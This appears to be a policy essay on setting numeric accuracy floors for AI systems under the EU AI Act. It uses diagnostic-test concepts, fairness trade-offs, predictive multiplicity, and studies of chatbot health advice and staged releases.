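An expert panel's guess is still opinion when a study treats it as fact. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, had three to five expert opinions on each of 1,429 cardiac arrest patients with unknown outcomes. They reported agreement with the experts separately from accuracy on patients with known outcomes, and found that bringing their model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. A regulator could require the same two separate results, which would at least show how much of a provider's evidence is opinion. Steging and Zbiegień add the legal difficulty that defendants cannot readily challenge a guess about what they would have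 done.

Employers have more room to experiment than courts do. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large company that randomly assigned applicants to recruiters, some more lenient than others, so the researchers could see what happened to applicants whom stricter recruiters would have rejected. They also designed an algorithm that favours applicants whose prospects are most uncertain, so that the company learns about people it would usually overlook. They estimated that the company would hire 27% of the applicants this algorithm chose for interview, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. However, they measured whether the company hired someone, and had job performance data for only a small subset of those hired.

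### What a randomised trial can still show

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding on bail. The judge made every decision, so nobody had to release people at random.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 defendants each contain the same unknown number who would offend if released. Without scores, judges detain 200 people, and 80 of those they release offend. With scores, judges detain 220, and 70 of those they release offend. The judges with scores must have detained ten more people who would have offended and ten more who would not. But nobody can calculate sensitivity, the share of would-be offenders who are detained, without knowing how many people would have offended. If 100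 in each group would have, the scores raised sensitivity from 20% to 30%. If 200 would have, the rise was from 60% to 65%.

A regulator therefore could not check whether the system met a sensitivity floor in this setting, but could check whether it improved decisions. Here it improved them only if the benefit of detaining one would-be offender exceeds the harm of wrongly detaining one other person. In the real trial, the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

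For software acting alone, such a trial gives only a range, because nobody knows how people would have behaved if the judge had been as lenient as the software. The range can still be informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores alone would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting missed hearings and new violent crime. The scores tended to produce more false positives.

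### When one person pays for another's benefit

A patient usually bears the harm of both a missed disease and a false alarm, and can refuse the test or the treatment. A defendant whom software wrongly labels dangerous loses their liberty for other people's safety, without being asked. D'Amour notes a similar split in lending, where a missed default mainly hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. Of these two errors, the lender's records show only the defaults, so a lender that sets its own accuracy floor will see its own losses far more clearly than the applicants'.

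Some people object to averaging these harms because it lets many small gains to others justify a grave wrong to one person. Under the net benefit formula, enough prevented thefts can justify jailing an innocent person for a month, and giving the month in jail more weight only raises the number of thefts required. On the rights-based view, benefits to others cannot cancel the innocent person's claim against being jailed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a technical standard sorts products into compliant and non-compliant, whereas protecting fundamental rights usually requires judging whether an interference is proportionate in its context.

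The best reply is that infectious disease testing also burdens some people to protect others. Blood services reject donors who test positive for HIV to protect recipients, and a false positive distresses a healthy donor for no medical benefit. People who isolate after a false positive COVID-19 test are also burdened for other people's safety. Few would call either practice a violation of rights, so it cannot always be wrong to impose the harm of an error on someone who does not benefit.

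But blood donors volunteer, a second test usually corrects the mistake, and isolation lasts days. The reply therefore supports accuracy floors for systems whose false positives are mild and quickly corrected, such as a request for one more document. It gives much less support to floors for systems whose errors lead to detention or lost income.

A regulator could answer part of the objection by limiting each person's risk as well as the total harm, as safety regulators do for workers. Suppose the limit for an innocent person is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a serious wrongful decision. If a system screens everyone monthly and its errors are independent, a specificity of 99.9% gives each innocent person a 1.2% yearly chance of a false positive. If every flag led straight to a serious decision, specificity would have to be about 99.992% to meet the limit. Someone who holds the rights-based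 view strictly would still object, because the regulator would be accepting some wrongful decisions in advance.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction about a person can help bring about the predicted outcome, whereas a detector's reading does not affect whether there is a leak. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case in which doctors do not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model puts patients with stem-cell transplants in that group. More of them then die because they do not get ECMO, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction.

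A system could meet an accuracy floor partly by causing the outcomes it predicts, including harmful ones. In lending, for example, a bank might charge higher interest to people whom software rates as risky, and the higher payments could push some of them into default. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, and showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

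*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from. Withholding the scores in randomly chosen cases, as in Dane County, gives a cleaner comparison. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the harder case in which a model both influences outcomes and determines which outcomes people can see, as when a lender's software decides who gets a loan.

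People change their behaviour when they know that AI is assessing them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected AI to assess them rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 on a seven-point scale) than those who expected a human (5.59), and as less intuitive. Participants believed that AI values analytical qualities more than humans do, which may not be true of a given system.

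Applicants behave slightly differently when they know an AI is assessing them, and this matters for testing. A provider might validate hiring software on past applicants who expected a human to assess them, then sell it to employers who must tell applicants about the AI. The FDA's yearly checks of influenza tests account for changes in the virus, and repeated testing could help with hiring software too. The test subjects would need to know what real applicants know, including any advice going around about how to beat the software.

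### The same rejection at many employers

An accuracy floor limits the share of decisions that are wrong, but not how often the errors fall on the same person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. The software scores applicants on how they play online games. Twelve of the games are the same for every job, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days. One bad session could therefore harm someone's applications during that time.

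Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Some may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose, but in a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant received a positive recommendation from at least one model. Applicants would have to submit 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

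A regulator could ask large vendors to report how many people their products reject repeatedly. Individual employers cannot calculate this, because each sees only its own applicants.

### One floor, many populations

Suppose software that predicts which students will drop out has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a university where 5% of students drop out, only 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 84% at one where 40% drop out. The software could meet the same minimum sensitivity and specificity at both universities, even though its flags would be much less reliable at the first.

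Doctors account for differences in prevalence by testing different groups of patients differently, and deployers could do something similar. If at least half of the flags should be correct, this software is suitable only where at least 11% of students drop out. The provider could state that minimum dropout rate in the instructions for use. A university that uses flags only to offer extra tutoring could accept a lower predictive value than one that uses them to withdraw funding.

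This solution works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same between sites, and the sepsis studies showed that they may not. The deployer also has to know the prevalence among its own cases. A university knows this, but a court that detains the people it considers most dangerous does not, because it cannot observe what they would have done if released.

### Why fairness measures conflict

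Differences in prevalence also cause trouble within a single deployer. The table applies software with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity to two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 280 |
| False positives | 160 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 70% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much more likely to be wrong for someone in group A. With p for prevalence and PPV for positive predictive value, the general relationship is:

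PPV / (1 − PPV) = (p / (1 − p)) × (sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

Positive predictive value depends only on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, their positive predictive values can therefore be equal only if their prevalence is equal. The exceptions are a system that produces no false positives and one that detects no cases.

Making the predictive values equal makes the false positive rates unequal. Raising group A's predictive value to 70% without detecting fewer cases would require increasing specificity in that group to 92.5%. The software would then wrongly flag 7.5% of the non-cases in group A and 20% of those in group B.

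A dispute over COMPAS, US software that predicts reoffending, made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true if the two groups have different recorded reoffending rates.

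The diagnostic method does not settle which measure of accuracy should be equal across groups, because its parts favour different measures. An action threshold treats everyone with the same probability of being a case alike, which favours equal predictive values. Separate floors for each group favour equal error rates. A regulator has to choose based on what happens to people who are flagged. If they are penalised, equal specificity protects innocent people in every group to the same degree. Equal sensitivity matters when a flag leads to help, because it gives people who need help the same chance of receiving it whatever their group.

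Recorded prevalence may be wrong. If police search one group more often, they will find more offences in that group even if all groups offend at the same rate. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can only partly measure the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when decision-makers had information that the records lack.

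Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Across all jobs in the pymetrics data, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a statistically significant gap as a sign of discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, after correcting for the number of comparisons. A provider that reports one figure per group for its whole product could miss these gaps.

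### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people, if they make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Someone rejected by one model but accepted by the other could reasonably ask why the provider chose the model that rejected them.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes this a question of accuracy, because its documentation rules mention accuracy for "specific persons". They propose that providers train a set of models with similar overall accuracy and calculate a conflict ratio for each individual, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Providers would give deployers a tool to calculate it for new cases, and deployers would involve a person when it is high. The researchers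 acknowledge that this goes beyond deployers' current duties.

The method is practical because a few hundred models are often enough, provided they differ in training data as well as settings. On COMPAS data, at least one of 500 trained models disagreed with the others for about 48% of people. The figure was 52% in an exhaustive search that produced more than 2 million models.

These figures overstate how arbitrary the decisions are, since a person is counted even if only one model in 500 gives a different prediction. The set also included models whose scores, after a penalty for complexity, were up to five percentage points below the best. The conflict ratio is more useful because it distinguishes a single differing model from an even split. But a ratio of 0 does not show that a prediction is right, because models trained on the same biased records could all make the same mistake.

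Laboratories have a category for results they cannot trust, such as the indeterminate result on a confirmatory HIV test. An AI system could also return an indeterminate result for people with a high conflict ratio. The regulator would then need to limit how many results can be indeterminate, because otherwise a provider could meet the accuracy thresholds by labeling every difficult case indeterminate.

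### Which Annex III uses come closest

Prevalence can vary between deployers for almost every use in Annex III, and between groups for almost every use that classifies people. The table therefore ranks some of the main uses by the other three assumptions. The rankings are approximate, and a product's details could move it up or down.

| Use | Can anyone establish the truth? | Do both errors fall on the same people? | Is the outcome independent of the system? |
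|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting gas leaks | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Triage of emergency patients | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Face recognition with a watchlist | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Checking benefit claims | Yes, by investigating a sample | No | Partly |
| Monitoring exams | Partly | No | Partly |
| Credit scoring | Only for approved applicants | Partly | No |
| Recruitment | Only for people hired | No | No |
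| Predicting reoffending | Only for people released | No | No |
| Assessing asylum claims | Rarely | No | No |

Regulators could set numeric accuracy floors for leak detection and emergency triage much as they do for diagnostic tests. They could also set floors for face recognition, benefit checks and exam monitoring, but they would need to limit what may happen to a person because of a flag.

Lenders and employers could gather some of the missing evidence by accepting a small random sample of the people their software would reject. This would lead to some bad loans and unproductive interviews, but those losses are modest compared with the value of knowing whether the software works. A randomised trial could show whether a system that predicts reoffending improves judges' decisions, but the provider could not prove that the system meets a minimum sensitivity. Asylum decisions are even harder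 to assess, because an authority that wrongly sends someone back may never find out what happened to them.

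## Why general-purpose systems resist a single floor

Unlike the uses in that ranking, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no single defined purpose. One person may ask a model to grade an essay while another asks it about chest pain. The AI Act classifies these as general-purpose AI models, and its accuracy requirement in Article 15 does not bind them as such, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

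### When a model brings the accuracy duty with it

Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. None of these rules requires a minimum accuracy on any task.

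The accuracy duty arises when someone puts the model to a high-risk use. If a company builds a language model into software that grades exams, that company is the provider of a high-risk system. It must meet Article 15 for the whole product, whoever trained the model. It can test accuracy without access to the model's internals, since a test needs only exam scripts and agreed grades. If the model's developer markets its own chatbot for grading exams, the developer has the duty instead.

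Under Article 25 of the Act, a university that licenses an ordinary chatbot and uses it to score applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the university with all of the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them. It is less clear what happens if a lecturer pastes an application into a chatbot without the university's knowledge.

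### Advice that no accuracy rule covers

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, criticise this arrangement for leaving out many uses with serious consequences. They argue that the law enforces accuracy where people already expect oversight, not where false but convincing answers may do the most harm. Their examples are summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and advising on health. The CV example is a mistake, because Annex III covers recruitment, and they list employment among the high-risk areas themselves.

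Software sold to diagnose illness is normally a medical device and may count as high-risk AI. A general chatbot that answers the same questions is usually neither, because its provider does not offer it for diagnosis. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, where a chatbot is more likely to replace a doctor than to supplement one. It classed 33% to 48% of answers about symptoms, conditions and care as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of answers giving general health information. In each country, more than half of users received at least one high-risk answer.

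Li, Yi and Chen do not conclude that the EU should simply extend Article 15. They think a more accurate model can do more harm if people stop checking it. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and users catch five of the errors. If a better model gets only six wrong but users no longer check, six errors get through instead of five. This justifies measuring what users do with the answers, but not tolerating the worse model.

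### Averages across tasks, and several errors in one answer

A floor for a diagnostic test applies to one marker in a defined population, whereas a chatbot's average error rate depends on what people ask. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers to general health questions and 40% of its answers about symptoms are high-risk. If a third of the questions in one country are about symptoms, 20% of all answers there are high-risk. If half of the questions in another country are about symptoms, the figure there is 25%. A regulator that allowed at most 22% would pass the chatbot in the first country and fail it in the second, although the software was identical. The provider could also improve its average by attracting more easy questions.

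A single answer is also hard to score, because a chatbot may name the right illness but recommend the wrong urgency and give a phone number that does not work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. If one correct suggestion counts as a "detection", a chatbot can raise its sensitivity by listing more conditions, so a floor on detection would have to be paired with a limit on wrong suggestions.

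### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and tested 18 models.

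The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, and all five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. The choice of measure matters even more for weaker models. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare in detail, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict measure but only from 98.5% to 100% on the lenient one, so a floor on the lenient measure would hardly distinguish the best of these models from the worst.

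These results probably understate how well the models handle ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A company that uses a model only on text could reasonably expect fewer failures, which is another reason to test each use separately.

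Medical advice varies in the same way. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 models 45 descriptions of symptoms, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor and staying at home. For 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high gave the right advice on some tries and the wrong advice on others. GPT-4.5 was either right on all ten tries or wrong on all ten in every case.

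Perfect consistency does not guarantee safety. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms with its randomness set near zero. The answers became more repeatable, but the model still recommended less urgent care than dangerous symptoms required.

The format of a test can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. It kept the medical facts fixed while varying the wording of each case and the form in which the model had to answer, and found that these choices affect the measured failure rate. A provider allowed to choose the format could therefore choose the one that produces the lowest failure rate.

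The 51.6% failure rate (33 of 64 runs) also rests on less evidence than it appears to, because the runs were variants of only four cases, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Running a case 16 times shows how stable the model's advice is for that case, but not how the model handles other emergencies, such as a stroke.

### Testing the model without its users

A model that can answer a question correctly can still fail to help the person asking it. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could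 use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions.

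In the transcripts, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

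A regulator could not have predicted these results from tests without human participants. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, but their scores predicted those of real people only weakly for choosing actions and not at all for identifying conditions.

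The study is limited because participants were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and because the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about what a user has not mentioned.

Some evidence suggests that better design helps with this. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One simply responded to what the user wrote, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average 27.6% higher. Independent clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot.

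This study measured whether the chatbot's list contained the diagnosis that a user later reported from a doctor. It did not measure what users decided to do, so it addresses only the first of Bean and colleagues' two problems. It also suggests that a floor should apply to the finished product, because the same underlying model performed differently depending on how it conducted the interview.

### Updates that nobody announces

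A company that builds on a general-purpose model often accesses it over the internet, and the model's developer can change it without changing its name. The company's accuracy figures then describe a version it no longer uses. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance can require a new conformity assessment, but a company that does not know about the change cannot ask for one.

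Newer versions are not reliably better at a given task. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement from older models to newer ones. The most accurate was o1-mini, at 74%, ahead of many later models. GPT-5 recognised emergencies on 17 or 18 of 20 tries, depending on its settings, while every other model recognised them on all 20. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the test included only two emergency cases. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports that the share of high-risk answers rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in two of them with GPT-5.2. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, so the rise does not prove that the models got worse.

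A company can protect itself by contracting for a fixed version and repeating its accuracy test before it accepts a new one. Repeating a software test on stored cases takes little work. Kopka and colleagues collected 9,900 answers with an automated script. But fixed versions do not stay available, and one model was missing from their comparison because OpenAI had already withdrawn it. Tests with people take longer to produce usable evidence. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

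### Floors for declared tasks

The diagnostic method still works if the floor applies to a task instead of a model. A provider could declare that its chatbot advises adults on whether chest pain needs an ambulance, and then show that it meets a minimum sensitivity and specificity, using a fixed interview, a defined population and a reference standard. The same chatbot would need separate evidence for children or for headaches.

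The AI Act generally lets providers define their product's purpose. If accuracy floors apply only to declared purposes, a provider can avoid them all by declaring none, even if people still ask its system about chest pain.

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment prohibits AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the prohibition whatever its provider says it is for. Legislators could use the same test to require accuracy floors for foreseeable tasks such as advice on symptoms. Providers can see what people ask their chatbots, so they could hardly claim that these tasks were unforeseeable. But the amendment sets no numeric threshold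 for safeguards. It requires them to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images without defining how much is sufficient.

### Grading errors by severity

Within a task, a regulator can set a separate limit for each kind of error according to the harm it does, as error grids do for glucose meters. Overall accuracy is not enough, as two models in the study by Kopka and colleagues show. Across 450 answers, o4-mini-high made 140 errors and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made 217. But 44 of o4-mini-high's errors recommended too little care, compared with one of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 is the better choice if recommending too little care is more than about 2.8 times as bad as recommending too much.

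A limit on each kind of error might look like this, using invented figures. Each rate applies to the people who could suffer that error.

| Error | Highest rate allowed | Cases needed to prove it, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone who needs an ambulance to stay at home | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Tells someone who needs a doctor this week to stay at home | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Sends someone to a doctor who could safely stay at home | 1 in 4 | 11 |

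The first row would require far more emergency cases than current studies use, since the two studies of care-seeking advice above contained two and four. A provider would have to collect thousands of varied emergencies, probably from hospital records, and rewrite them as patients would describe them, because doctors describe symptoms differently.

### Floors on consistency

A regulator could also require a system to give the right advice on all of, say, ten tries in at least 95% of cases. Article 15 offers some support for this because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Consistency matters most where people have a claim to equal treatment. For example, two applicants who submit equally good essays should not get different grades because the software generated different words.

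The requirement must be for consistently correct answers, and how a provider meets it needs checking. Kopka and colleagues tried combining each model's ten answers into one. Taking the least urgent advice raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points, because the models usually recommended too much care, but it would be a dangerous way to meet an accuracy floor. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 recognised one of the two emergencies on all ten tries and the other on seven. Under the least-urgent rule, it would miss the second emergency, and its sensitivity for emergencies would fall from 85% to 50%.

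Testers can find consistent errors, which is one advantage of such errors over random ones. If a model always misjudges headaches, the provider can fix the problem or exclude headaches from the declared task, but it has no topic to exclude if the model misjudges one question in 50 at random.

### What a staged release can detect

Regulators can also let a product reach patients gradually, with less supervision at each stage. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. Beyond the 500th patient, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so the pilot also has a narrow declared task.

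The numbers of patients determine which errors the reviews can reveal. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one error, assuming physicians recognise every error they review.

| True error rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

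If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. Finding no errors in all 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin, but it would be poor evidence for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

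Errors that affect only a few patients are harder to find. Suppose one of the treatments is unsuitable during pregnancy and 2% of patients are pregnant. The first 500 patients would include about ten pregnant women, and even if the system treated all ten correctly, it might still get one in four pregnant patients wrong over the long run. The provider could test this better before release with several hundred invented patients who mention a pregnancy, or who mention it only when asked. Physicians will also miss some errors, especially if they see only what the patient told the AI. If they recognise half, finding no errors in 500 patients rules out only error rates above about 1.2%.

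The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and an update raised the error rate to 1%, they would find the first error after about five weeks on average.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports on a clinic study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of 3%. The chatbot made no errors or as many as six, depending on how serious an error must be to count, so a staged release needs graded definitions of error before it starts. The study took place at one hospital without a comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

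Staged release works best when each stage has its own floor. Utah's stages set how many patients the system must treat before supervision loosens. A floor would also set how many errors, and of what kind, should keep supervision from loosening.

### Should a regulator approve general-purpose AI before release?

Some people want to go further and let a public agency keep general-purpose AI off the market until its developer has proved it safe, as the FDA does with new drugs. In a 2024 report, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, saw promise in parts of this approach but did not propose copying the FDA wholesale. It particularly emphasised evidence. Drug companies run trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them, but AI developers have no comparable reason to find out whether their products work.

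In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell judged approval regulation, in which a company must carry out certain experiments before the government will license its product, a poor fit for the most advanced models if applied simply. A regulator would struggle to define the product and to estimate harms that nobody has yet observed. Responsibility is spread across many companies, and some of the risks could extend well beyond a product's users. They did not rule approval out, and they expected better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the obstacles.

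The comparison with drugs is weaker than supporters suggest in one respect. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but they are trained to judge when that makes sense. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no doctor to make that judgment. If an agency approved a model for a few tested tasks, people could still use it for any others, perhaps with more confidence than before.

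Since 2024 the case for trials has become stronger than the case for licensing whole models. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators require testing with real users before any public release in healthcare, starting with scenarios and moving towards realistic conditions as models succeed. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compared this testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines, according to mivision (2026). An agency that relied on exam questions could have approved all three models in the study, although none of them helped the public more than an internet search.

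The Oxford trial collected its data in about eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, roughly £3,000 in total. Staff and software cost more than that, and trials with real patients would take longer. Developers may object that such trials are too slow for products that change every few months, but they could run one of this size for each major version of a health chatbot. A regulator could require this without deciding whether the underlying model is safe for every other use.
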